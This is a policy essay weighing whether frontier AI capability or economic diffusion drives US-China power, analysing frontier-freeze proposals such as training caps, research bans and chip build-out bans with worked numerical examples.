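In the middle row, the follower speeds up when its models reach the level at which the leader's models began to help with research. It stays six months behind, but six months now covers twice as much progress. The gap in what the two countries' models can do can therefore widen even if the lag in months stays the same.

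If only American laboratories had accelerated since late 2025, China's lag should have grown by about half. Published estimates show no such rise. Chinese developers may have accelerated too, or the American acceleration may be smaller than METR's central estimate. The gap may also have widened among unreleased models. Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are counted, and rivals can't copy the outputs of a model that nobody outside the company can use.

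Computing power is the best reason to expect the leader to keep gaining. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), in which the company proposed locking in a lead, argues that laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and so find better methods. It cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of AI computing power at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. These figures overstate the gap in computing power between laboratories, since the same paper describes Chinese companies smuggling American chips and renting them in South-East Asia. Tadepalli's objection doesn't much weaken the case for an American lead, because the United States has an advantage in both AI researchers and experiments, whichever caused Anthropic's acceleration.

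Chinese laboratories can offset part of this advantage by learning from American models. Anthropic accuses them of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect model outputs for training, and of using American models as research tools. As long as such methods work, faster American progress also speeds up Chinese progress to some extent.

### Power that doesn't need a changed economy

Ding's theory leaves out military power, prestige and control of supply chains. A war or a successful hacking campaign could be over before a technology affects productivity. If AI gives a large advantage in such a conflict, the country with the best models could win while most of its firms still used AI only for simple tasks such as writing emails.

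Anthropic makes this argument about hacking and weapons, predicting that a government could deploy new abilities of this kind "in weeks, not years". Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026 that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A small team at a spy agency with the same model could have used such flaws before anyone fixed them.

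Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model is now about as good at cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. Even a lead that short may give attackers enough time to do lasting harm, because intruders who get into a power company's network can create other ways in and may stay after the company has repaired the original flaw.

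Defence depends much more on diffusion. After developers fix a flaw in a program, every hospital and water company that uses it still has to install the new version. Many run old equipment that they are afraid to switch off. A country could therefore have the best models for attack and still be badly exposed to attack itself.

The history of weapons supports both sides. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the American and Japanese navies got far more out of carriers in the Second World War because they had worked out how to fight with them. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but that didn't stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control of Eastern Europe, partly because the Americans had only about 50 bombs as late as mid-1948. By contrast, a country with enough chips can run thousands of copies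 of an AI model as soon as it has one.

Drones and missiles still have to be built in factories, and China has more factories. These weapons may not need the best models either. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. A country might gain more from producing ten times as many of these weapons than from controlling them with a model six months newer.

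Control of a supply chain can come from industrial capacity as well as invention. The United States can restrict China's access to AI chips because it and its allies have the most advanced technology for designing and making them. China can restrict the supply of rare-earth magnets, which go into motors and missiles, because it built most of the world's capacity to refine the metals, even though American and Japanese researchers invented the strongest of these magnets. So cyber operations are where a frontier lead most clearly gives power directly, while power from weapons and supply chains also depends on manufacturing.

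### AI compared with electricity

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that nearly 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. At a similar stage, about 20 per cent had used the internet, and personal computers took three years to reach that level. If AI raises productivity within five years, rather than the roughly forty that electric motors took, a rival has less time to catch up before the leader collects the gains.

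AI ran on phones and computers that its users already owned, so it could spread quickly to people at desks but much more slowly to farms and building sites.

If AI also replaces some of the engineers whom Ding considers essential, America's larger supply of them will matter less. But that would not necessarily help the country with the best models. China could make up for its shortage of AI engineers with cheap open-weight models, if the models were good enough for the work and it had the chips to run them. The frontier leader would gain most if only the newest models could do an engineer's job reliably.

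*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the fullest answer to the claim that AI will spread unusually fast. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, the first use of those products, and the slow changes in firms and laws that follow. Faster progress in methods doesn't remove the limits on the later stages. They note that about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but that it assisted only an estimated 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

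People are right to adopt AI slowly in dangerous work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool that the American company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in a study at one hospital system it missed two-thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. A hospital that had waited for independent results would have lost little. In a September 2025 follow-up, they stressed that calling AI "normal" didn't mean it was unimportant, since they also regard electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

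Evidence from 2026 supports much of their view. Most executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had yet to see AI affect their firms' productivity. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded them by the standards expected of staff. The two best models averaged 65 per cent in October. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82 per cent, though no model met the standard for employees on any task. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor was not surprised that models did poorly on METR's open-ended tasks, and he called for much more work on such tests.

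METR's findings at Anthropic are harder to reconcile with the normal-technology view, because they suggest that a whole company changed how it works within about a year. But an AI laboratory is close to an ideal adopter. Its staff understand the technology and work on computers, and automatic tests can check much of what they produce. A hospital has none of these advantages, so the findings are better evidence that invention can speed up than that diffusion can.

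If invention speeds up and diffusion doesn't, the gap between what models can do and what most firms have learned to do with them will grow. New capabilities would then matter most to the few organisations that can use them quickly, such as AI laboratories and intelligence agencies. The normal-technology view could be right about the economy even as the frontier became more important for espionage.

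### What there is to spread

No country can spread a technology that doesn't exist yet, and small improvements at the frontier can make new uses practical. Suppose an insurance claim takes 20 steps, and an error at any step ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes 36 per cent of claims correctly (0.95²⁰). At 99 per cent, it completes 82 per cent. An insurer might have no use for the weaker model, however well trained its staff, but reorganise a department around the better one. Real systems can catch and correct some errors, which makes the difference smaller.

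Anthropic's May paper describes four fronts in the competition between the United States and China: the intelligence of models, their adoption at home, the worldwide distribution of AI systems, and each country's resilience, meaning its political stability during the economic change. Anthropic ranks intelligence first, partly because it expects better models to win more customers at home and abroad. But it accepts that China could make up for less intelligent models by adopting near-frontier AI faster and selling it cheaply. In one of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, China's models are slightly worse than America's, but the balance of power shifts towards China because China uses AI better.

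Anthropic has a commercial interest in the ranking because it sells frontier models. The restrictions it proposes on Chinese companies and the government support it requests for exporting American AI would both help it against competitors. Anthropic also profits when Americans adopt AI faster, so it has an interest in the admission about adoption too, though that admission might look more trustworthy because it weakens the case for intelligence. The paper is useful for its reasoning, and it shows that even a company with good reason to put models first doesn't think they are sufficient.

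The argument that capability drives adoption is only partly convincing. Chinese models already attract users with low prices, and a furniture maker may not need the best model to answer customers' questions. Furman's view that firms use only a small part of what existing models can do also suggests that limited capability isn't holding most of them back. Capability matters more for robots, where better software seems to be the main thing missing.

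The frontier determines which uses of AI countries can spread, but not which country spreads them best. If an American model makes automated claims handling practical and a Chinese model can do the same six months later, insurers in both countries can reorganise. Decisions by their governments and managers will then affect the outcome for much longer than six months.

This reply depends on rivals getting comparable models fairly soon. That might not happen if the leader kept its best models private, as Anthropic partly did with Mythos Preview, and rivals couldn't reproduce them. Anthropic also observes that Chinese laboratories seem to be moving away from open source and keeping their best models private. This would affect other countries most, since Chinese firms could still use the models.

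### When each view holds

Comin and Mestieri's formula gives a rough boundary between the two views for economic power. Suppose a country gets every new technology half a year before its rival but uses it 10 per cent less intensively. In the long run, the head start makes up for the lower use only if improving technology raises income by about 30 per cent a year:

g × 0.5 = −ln(0.9) ÷ 0.7, so g ≈ 0.30.

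With a two-year head start, the longest lead that Anthropic hopes to lock in, the boundary falls to about 7.5 per cent a year. Both rates are far above the growth rates of today's rich economies. The formula gives only a rough estimate of the effect's size because it assumes steady growth and an equal delay in every technology.

Diffusion therefore matters more as long as rivals can get good models within months and firms need years to reorganise. This describes most of the economy at the end of 2026. The frontier would become more important if AI raised economic growth several times over, if the leader's research accelerated in a way that rivals could not copy, or if only the newest models could do valuable work and the leader kept them to itself.

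A lead at the frontier can give a government an advantage in cyber operations without faster economic growth or changes in how firms work. The government needs only a model that finds software flaws its rival can't yet find, a small team that can exploit them, and targets that are slow to install patches.

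## What a frontier freeze stops and what it leaves growing

Most of what the heads of American AI companies have asked for would slow the frontier without stopping it. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four largest laboratories endorsed slower development in September 2026. Dario Amodei explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm the results, not halting training. In November, he called a pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and proposed speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A few weeks later, he backed a pause on the condition that China take part.

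The think tank IFP has proposed a way to slow frontier AI development that could also speed up diffusion. If automated AI research became too dangerous, the government would encourage companies to move chips and staff into running existing models, building applications or making the research safer.

A frontier freeze is stricter. Proposals for one differ in how much they would forbid:

- A training cap forbids training runs that use more than a set amount of computing.
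- A research ban also restricts the search for better ways to build general AI models.
- A build-out ban also stops the building of AI chips or data centres.

### From a training cap to a ban on chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a training cap, which it calls a "Compute Pause Button". Such caps limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify the largest run allowed. The strictest limit is 10²⁴ operations, or a trillion trillion, and the loosest is a thousand times higher.

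Models would keep improving under a cap on training compute. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that developers would still find better training data and algorithms. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, according to an estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, it falls tenfold in about two years, so if governments set the cap at a tenth of the compute used in the largest existing training run, developers could match today's best model under the cap around two years later.

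For this reason, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also want a research ban. Their draft treaty would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². It would restrict work on new training methods, possibly for decades, and the United States and China could each veto changes. But companies could keep using existing models, and the draft exempts AI with a specific application, such as self-driving cars.

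The draft would also leave small users alone. Anyone could own up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Each H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so at full speed 16 of them would take a week to reach the level that requires approval:

10²² ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 630,000 seconds.

The chips that a company could legally hide would take about two years to exceed the limit for a new model. A furniture maker could therefore adapt an existing model to its own catalogue without asking permission, but a secret laboratory would need far more chips than it could legally hide.

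Bans on building new computing capacity are rarer. IFP mentions a recent proposal to ban AI data centres and objects that it would also prevent people from using new computing power to solve other problems. Two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* limit the size of training runs and also limit computing speed, to the equivalent of roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100 chips. Depending on what counts as one system, these speed limits could restrict running models as well as training them.

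Scher and colleagues considered going further and scrapping chips. They acknowledge that a country with chips could break the agreement and build dangerous AI quickly, whereas a country without chips or chip factories might need a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips because people need them to run existing models. Any freeze involves this trade-off, since the chips that let more people use existing AI could also train the next model.

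### Standstill or common ceiling

A standstill holds each country at its current level, while a common ceiling lets countries below the limit catch up to it. The effect of either depends on what else the agreement forbids.

| | Standstill | Common ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap | Each country keeps its own limit, but better methods still improve models in both | The follower may train up to the shared limit, and better methods still improve models in both |
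| Research ban | Both countries keep roughly the models they have | The follower may use approved methods to reach the limit, then has to stop |
| Build-out ban | The gaps in models and in computing power both remain | The follower can catch up only as far as its existing chips allow |

All four numerical limits on training are formally common ceilings, but a ceiling set below existing models works much like a standstill. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Under their proposed treaty, China could keep R1 and its successors and America its better models, but neither could train a replacement on the same scale. Under the loosest ceiling, 10²⁷ operations, a Chinese laboratory could use 250 times as much computing as R1 needed.

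Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. But American companies could keep using their existing models, so the country would mainly give up the chance to extend its lead. Its lead in models available to the public might even grow for a while, because a company with a stronger unreleased model could apparently release it after the freeze began. The draft classifies models by when developers created them rather than when they released them.

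A standstill would be hard to negotiate. Salib argued that China would reject permanent second place, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one of the treaties Finke surveys, offers a precedent. It limited Japan's battleship tonnage to three-fifths of America's or Britain's. Japan resented the ratio and announced its withdrawal in 1934. *Everyone Is Watching the Wrong AI Race* (2026), from Choyleva's consultancy Enodo Economics, argues that any binding rule would lock in someone's lead, and that neither country will sign one that locks in the other's.

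*The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in September President Trump rejected even a slowdown, saying that America had to stay ahead of China. The same weekend, President Xi was promoting a Chinese-led network for open-source AI to developing countries. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent ruling out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". It also describes a post by China's state broadcaster that set conditions for talks on AI. The two sides would have to distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and any rules would have to bind American companies equally. Those conditions fit a common ceiling better than a standstill.

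### What continues under each version

Firms could keep adopting AI under every version of the freeze, but a build-out ban would eventually leave them short of chips. The last two columns of the table compare the countries as they stood at the end of 2026.

| Activity | Training cap | Research ban | Build-out ban | Who is ahead | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption by firms | Continues | Continues | Continues until chips run short | Roughly level | Weak |
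| Products built on existing models | Continues | Continues, with limits on retraining | Continues until chips run short | US in software, China in machines | Moderate |
| Falling prices | Continues | Slows | May reverse | China | Moderate |
| Robot production | Continues | Continues | Continues | China, by far | Strong |
| Power supply | Continues | Continues | Continues, with less need for it | China | Strong |
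| Chip-making | Continues | Continues under monitoring | Stops for AI chips | US and its allies | Strong |
| Worker training | Continues | Continues | Continues | US in 2021 | Out of date |

AI gets cheaper because of better chips, more efficient models and competition between suppliers. A research ban would prevent many of the gains in model efficiency, because many of the methods that make a model cheaper also let developers train a stronger one for the same money. Chinese developers have relied on such methods. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reports that these developers accept some loss of accuracy to make models faster and cheaper. Under a build-out ban, prices could rise because a growing number of users would compete for the same chips.

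Robot production would continue under a build-out ban that exempted the small chips inside robots. A freeze would then leave China's large lead in making robots intact, but it might hold back the software that makes robots useful. A model that helps a robot weld car doors would probably qualify as a specific application under the draft treaty, but a general model that lets a robot do any household job looks more like the research the treaty would restrict. If humanoid robots mainly lack general intelligence, a research ban could leave China with an enormous capacity to make machines that few factories want.

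An agreement about AI models would leave China in control of the supply of magnets, batteries and raw materials. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* finds that China could use that control to hold up the production of robots and self-driving vehicles elsewhere.

China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and Rhodium Group identifies power supply as the main constraint on new data centres outside China. Chinese companies generally have enough power but too few advanced chips to use it. During a freeze of several years, the United States could build power stations and China could build chip factories.

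A freeze might make it easier to train workers. Teachers and managers now plan courses around tools that change every few months, and a firm can reasonably put off reorganising if it expects a much better model next year. A freeze would remove that reason to wait. No data show how many firms are waiting for this reason, so the effect could be small.

### Chips for running models

A country with good models and willing firms still can't spread AI widely without enough inference compute, the chip time needed to run the models. Agents need much more of it than chatbots do, because they may read hundreds of files and call the model hundreds of times to finish one job. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips, and expected growth to slow.

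Most of that capacity is American or belongs to American companies. Several estimates put the gap with China at around ten to one, but they measure different things:

- Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives the United States ten times as much computing power in total.
- BOFIT cites an estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese ones in 2025.
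- Anthropic cites a study that puts the future American advantage at about 11 to one, if the United States tightens its export controls.

The investment figure includes buildings and power equipment, and Anthropic's figure assumes a policy the company is lobbying for. Huawei's 2026 output, at 4 per cent of Nvidia's, makes the gap look larger, but that comparison leaves out Google's and Amazon's own chips and the foreign chips that Chinese companies obtain. Ten to one is a reasonable estimate of the gap, but the true ratio could easily be six or fifteen to one.

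China has about 4.6 times as many workers as the United States. If the United States has ten times as much AI computing power in total, it has about 45 times as much per worker. This overstates the difference for ordinary use, because American data centres serve customers worldwide and American laboratories use much of the capacity for training and experiments.

### Whether China has enough

Chinese models processed about 140 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day in March 2026, up from around 100 billion at the start of 2024, according to official figures that BOFIT reports. A shortage of chips has therefore not prevented very fast growth. The March total is about 230,000 tokens a day, or roughly two novels, for each of the 602 million people in the official count of AI users. Sessions on Chinese AI apps typically last two minutes, which is too short to read that much, so much of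 the total must come from software that calls the models automatically, including agents.

The harder question is whether China could support agents across its economy. Suppose 100 million Chinese workers each had an agent that used 5 million tokens a day, a plausible amount for someone who delegates programming or paperwork. They would use

100 million × 5 million = 500 trillion tokens a day.

Added to the March total, that makes 640 trillion tokens, about 4.6 times the March figure. China could meet this demand in a year if its capacity grew at the rate Epoch AI estimates for the world, or in a little over two years if capacity only doubled annually. These figures are rough, since some tokens take far more computation to produce than others, and a more efficient model could reduce the need for chips. China appears to have enough chips to spread chatbots and simple business software, but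 too few for a large part of its workforce to use agents heavily. At these growth rates, the shortage would delay diffusion by a year or two.

A freeze would free some computing power for users. If half of each country's AI chips now do training and research, a strict research ban would roughly double the computing power available to users in both. The ratio between the countries would stay the same, but the extra chips might help China more. A Chinese company short of computing power could use them at once, while an American one may be held back mainly by how slowly it reorganises. A training cap would free fewer chips, because laboratories would keep running experiments.

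Extra chips can also make up for a weaker model on some tasks. If a model writes a working program on 40 per cent of its attempts, and an automatic test can recognise one that works, five independent attempts will produce at least one success 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the gain is usually smaller. During a freeze, repeated attempts would be one of the few ways left to get more out of a model. China needs this method more because its models are weaker, but the United States has more chips to run it.

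### How China could get more chips

China could buy American chips if both governments allowed it. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department approved sales of Nvidia's H200, the company's second most powerful chip, to ten large Chinese technology firms, according to AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'* (2026). Approval does not guarantee delivery, and five months earlier The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) had argued that China did not want the chips on offer. Chinese companies seem keener than their government. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of access to restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

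BOFIT reports that the value of China's chip imports rose 58 per cent in the first seven months of 2026, to $362 billion, but the volume rose only about 8 per cent. Most of the increase came from higher prices. The figures also cover every kind of chip, so they don't show how many more AI chips China is buying.

China could instead make its own chips, but it would need lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML can build the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, and China is barred from buying it. According to Enodo Economics, a state-backed firm in Shanghai reportedly began making China's first home-grown immersion machines in late July 2026. These are an older type that uses deep ultraviolet light. Factories can use them to make fairly advanced chips by printing each layer several times, but this is slower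 and ruins more chips.

Enodo Economics regards the Shanghai machine as a sign that China could keep spreading AI even if it lost access to foreign equipment. The evidence so far is thin, consisting of press reports and an unnamed specialist who told one of the firm's private meetings that he had seen such a machine. The firm, which sells access to these meetings, concedes that the machines may not yet work well enough for commercial production.

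Memory could hold China back as much as lithography does. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and Anthropic reports that China can't yet make it at scale. This matters particularly for diffusion, because memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a model. Chinese firms are gaining market share in ordinary memory while their larger foreign competitors concentrate on high-bandwidth memory, and this may give the Chinese firms the money and experience to start making it too.

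A freeze agreement would have to settle whether American export controls stay in force. Amodei wants to keep them while the United States seeks cooperation with China on safety. One argument for the controls is that China would use the chips to train rival models, and inspectors who could verify how chips were used would weaken that argument. But the chips could also run AI for the Chinese military, so the United States would still have a reason to keep the controls. This decision could matter more for diffusion than where the agreement sets the limit on training.

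### Who may use the best existing models

Chinese firms can't openly use the best American models. Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee that since September 2025 Anthropic had barred users in China and companies anywhere whose majority owners are based there. OpenAI also blocks access from China. American firms face few obstacles to using Chinese models, since the Trump administration has exempted Chinese open-weight models from its unpublished rules for frontier AI, according to the Center for American Progress. An American insurer therefore has more models to choose from than a Chinese insurer, which is mostly limited to Chinese ones.

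While both countries are advancing, the Chinese insurer waits a few months and gets a model as good as the one it missed. During a freeze, it would not get one. This would be a large disadvantage only for jobs that the best American models alone can do reliably. A freeze would then preserve the gap between the models each country has available to spread, however good either country is at spreading them.

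Open-weight models narrow this gap, because the best of them are only months behind the American frontier. BOFIT reports that four of the five best open-weight models are Chinese. But Chinese firms can download only what developers release, and a freeze might make developers less willing to release their models. A developer normally loses little by giving a model away, because a better one will soon replace it. Under a freeze, its best model would stay valuable for years, so it would have a stronger reason to keep the model closed and charge for it. Chinese laboratories already earn little from open models, which they hope will attract customers for cloud services.

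A freeze would also make secrets more valuable. A copy of a leading American model stolen today will be out of date within a year, but during a freeze, one successful theft by a Chinese spy agency could close the gap for good. Training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one would have a similar effect if the agreement allowed enough training, as a common ceiling might. American companies would therefore have to protect their models for as long as the freeze lasted.

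Governments could tighten access for everyone if they decided that existing models were already too dangerous. *The Closing Window* (2026) would let people keep running existing systems because they are not catastrophically dangerous. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips that could run it. The United States has already restricted some models for security reasons. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order took the models off the market for weeks.

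The later a freeze comes, the more likely it is to restrict the use of AI as well as its development. Negotiators who feared hacking by the strongest models might limit them to approved organisations, leaving other firms in both countries with weaker ones. These could still process invoices or answer customers, so much of the ordinary spread of AI could continue. But the United States would lose some of the economic benefit of its lead, because fewer of its firms could use the strongest models.

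## Whether a freeze would lock in the leader's advantage

Someone who thinks a freeze would lock in little of America's advantage over China has to defend five premises:

1. The economic advantage from AI comes mainly from using it widely, and less from having the best model.
2. A freeze stops the training of better models but lets firms go on adopting existing ones.
3. Existing models are good enough for much of the work that firms could give to AI.
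4. The follower's models are nearly as good as the leader's, and its firms can keep using them.
5. The follower spreads AI through its economy faster than the leader does. (This is the weakest premise.)

Conclusion: during a freeze, the follower can make up for its weaker models by using them more, so the leader's advantage doesn't last.

The premise about faster adoption is the weakest because there is so little evidence for it. The two countries have tried AI at roughly the same rate, and no comparable figures show how far their firms have reorganised to use it. China's lead in factory robots is mostly in conventional automation. Without faster adoption, the argument shows only that a freeze leaves much of the contest open, not who would win it.

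The other premises have exceptions. Better models give a country an advantage in hacking whether or not its firms use them. Existing models can't yet do most of the jobs people want humanoid robots for. And Chinese firms could run short of good models if Chinese developers stopped releasing theirs.

The argument also leaves out what would happen without a freeze. A freeze helps the follower only if the follower would otherwise have done worse. If China was going to overtake the United States anyway, a freeze might just delay that.

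### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers and isn't a forecast. Suppose a country's yearly gain from AI equals the percentage of its work that uses AI, multiplied by the quality of its models. The leader has models of quality 1.0 and uses AI in 20 per cent of its work, a share that rises by 5 percentage points a year. The follower has models of quality 0.9 and uses AI in 15 per cent of its work, but its share rises by 8 points a year. The leader therefore starts with a gain of 20 and the follower with 13.5.

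In a standstill, both countries keep the models they have. After t years their gains are equal if

20 + 5t = 0.9 × (15 + 8t), so t = 6.5 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 3 years.

From then on the follower is ahead, even though its models are still worse.

This result depends heavily on its weakest premise, which is how much faster the follower adopts AI than the leader. If the follower's use rose by 5 percentage points a year, the same as the leader's, it would never overtake. At 7 points it would overtake in five years. At 6 points it would need 16 years, by which time the leader would be using AI for more than 100 per cent of its work. That is impossible, so in practice the follower would never overtake. A follower that adopts AI only slightly faster than the leader therefore gains very little from a freeze.

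The leader could also defend its position without better models. If its adoption rose by 7.2 points a year instead of 5, the follower would stop gaining on it. A government that wanted to keep its lead during a freeze would therefore have good reason to help its hospitals and small manufacturers adopt AI.

The follower's quality of 0.9 is the least supported number in the estimate, because nobody knows how to convert a lead of three to eight months into a difference in the value of work. At 0.8, the follower would need almost six years to catch up, and below about 0.63 it never would. A single number also hides differences between jobs. For a job that only the leader's models can do reliably, the follower's quality is close to zero, no matter how many of its firms want to use AI.

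A freeze might also change how fast firms adopt AI. If many firms were waiting for better models before using AI, and a freeze halved the growth of use in both countries, the follower would need six years instead of three to catch up. If a freeze instead led firms to stop waiting and reorganise around existing models, the follower might overtake the leader sooner. But the leader would benefit more from this change if more of its firms than the follower's had been waiting.

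### What would have happened without a freeze

To find the effect of the freeze, we have to compare it with what would have happened without it. In the table, we keep the original adoption rates and vary only how the follower's models would have developed relative to the leader's.

| Follower's relative quality without a freeze | Overtakes without a freeze | Overtakes in a standstill | Whom the standstill helps |
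|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.9 | After 3 years | After 3 years | Neither |
| Falls by 5 per cent a year | Never | After 3 years | The follower |
| Rises steadily to 1.0 in two years | After 1.8 years | After 3 years | The leader |

In the first row, better models raise both countries' gains by the same proportion, so they don't affect the date. But a freeze would still reduce those gains. If models would otherwise have doubled in quality by the third year, each country would gain half as much that year.

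In the second row, the follower's gain rises to 86 per cent of the leader's after about three and a half years, then falls further behind. Its adoption grows much faster throughout, but the widening gap in quality cancels this out. Even if the follower's quality relative to the leader's fell by only 3 per cent a year, it would never catch up, while at 2 per cent it would overtake after five and a half years. This is the case to expect if AI speeds up AI research and the leader benefits most. A freeze would then take away the leader's best means of staying ahead.

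In the third row, the follower's models catch up while its adoption is also growing faster. It would overtake when

(0.9 + 0.05t) × (15 + 8t) = 20 + 5t,

which gives about 1.8 years. The standstill stops its models at 0.9 and so gives the leader another 14 months in front.

Published estimates of China's lag show no clear trend, which fits the first row best. But the gap in capability can widen while the lag in months stays steady, as in the second row. The evidence isn't good enough to rule out any of the three.

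### When adoption reaches its limit

No country will use AI for all its work. Suppose use stops at 80 per cent in both countries. The follower reaches that limit first, after about eight years, and its gain then stays at 72. The leader passes 72 after about 10.4 years and reaches 80 after 12. It is then permanently ahead, 80 to 72, because the two countries use AI equally and only the quality of their models differs.

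A long enough freeze would therefore lock in the leader's advantage, but only after several years in which the follower was ahead. Those years still matter because a country can invest what it earns during them. The follower's cumulative gains are higher than the leader's from about the sixth year until about the fifteenth.

A common ceiling would change the result because it would let the follower's models catch up. If catching up took two years, the follower would overtake the leader after 1.8 years, as in the third row of the table. It would stay ahead until the leader's adoption also reached the limit, after 12 years. From then on, both countries would have a gain of 80.

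In this example, the leader can be ahead of, level with or behind the follower after a freeze begins, even if neither country changes how fast it adopts AI. The effect of a freeze depends on how long it lasts, whether the follower is allowed to catch up to the limit, and what would have happened without it. A claim that a freeze would favour China or the United States is incomplete unless it specifies all three.

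### When a freeze ends

A freeze could end because the agreed period was over, because governments decided that new models had become safe enough, or because one country broke the agreement. Suppose again that the follower's relative quality falls by 5 per cent a year whenever no freeze is in force. The follower would still never overtake the leader with a two-year freeze, but with a five-year freeze it would be ahead from the third year until soon after the eighth.

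The restart could also be abrupt. Chip factories might have kept working through the five years, and researchers might have collected ideas they weren't allowed to try at full scale. If the leader then made up for all the lost progress at once, the follower's gain would drop from 110 per cent of the leader's to 85 per cent, and the follower would have been ahead for only two years.

The leader's prospects when a freeze ends depend mostly on computing power. McGuire estimated in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China would produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. If that share doubled every two years, it would be about 11 per cent after a five-year freeze and 64 per cent after ten years. This assumed growth rate is probably too high for the first few years, since Huawei's output falls relative to Nvidia's in 2027 in Anthropic's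 figures. But the calculation illustrates why the United States would have much more to fear from a long freeze than a short one if chip-making were allowed to continue.

American control of the tools and designs behind advanced chips will probably weaken with time. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite estimates that this control has a half-life of five to ten years. Taken literally, 50 to 71 per cent of it would remain after five years, and 25 to 50 per cent after ten. The figure is rough, and it appears in a part of the article that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote, according to a note at the end.

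Simon Thomas, an executive quoted by Enodo Economics, gives an example of how fast such a lead can shrink. He runs Paragraf, which makes electronic devices from graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. He estimates that Paragraf started out seven or eight years ahead of everyone else and that Chinese firms are now only a couple of years behind. This is one man's estimate in a small industry, and graphene devices are much easier to make than the best AI chips.

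The naval limits that Japan had resented ended in December 1936, and within a year it began building the *Yamato*, the heaviest battleship in history. Japan completed two ships of that class, while the United States completed ten new battleships between 1941 and 1944 because it had far more steel and many more shipyards. Japan was free to build after the limits ended, but it lacked the industrial capacity to win a building race. After an AI freeze, chips and electricity would matter as steel and shipyards did then. At present, the United States is ahead in chips and China is ahead in electricity.

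The way a freeze ends could make such a race less likely. In Astral Codex Ten's imaginary dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of a pause wants the two countries to agree in advance on a red line that would start it and on green lines, the controls that would have to be in place before development resumed. Both countries would then restart gradually and under the same rules, which would limit the advantage of having stockpiled chips. But the country that expected to gain from a restart could argue that the controls were already good enough, and the other could keep finding faults.

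### What American officials fear

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent objected that China won't pause. That is a reason for the United States not to stop alone, but it doesn't show that a mutual freeze would hurt the country. The Center for American Progress noticed this distinction when it suggested that Chinese cooperation might change Bessent's mind, though it acknowledged that it might not.

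Bessent's other remarks suggest that he might still object. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports that he told an event hosted by the news site Breitbart that nothing else would matter if China pulled away in AI. This is close to the view that the frontier decides national power. But a freeze that both countries observed would prevent China from pulling away in models, so his fear is mainly a reason to oppose a freeze that China could secretly break.

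He also regards the lead as useful in negotiations. In June he repeated that China was willing to talk because of the lead, "so we have to stay ahead" (press report republished by Senator Banks's office, 2026). If he is right, a freeze would preserve this leverage only if it preserved the lead.

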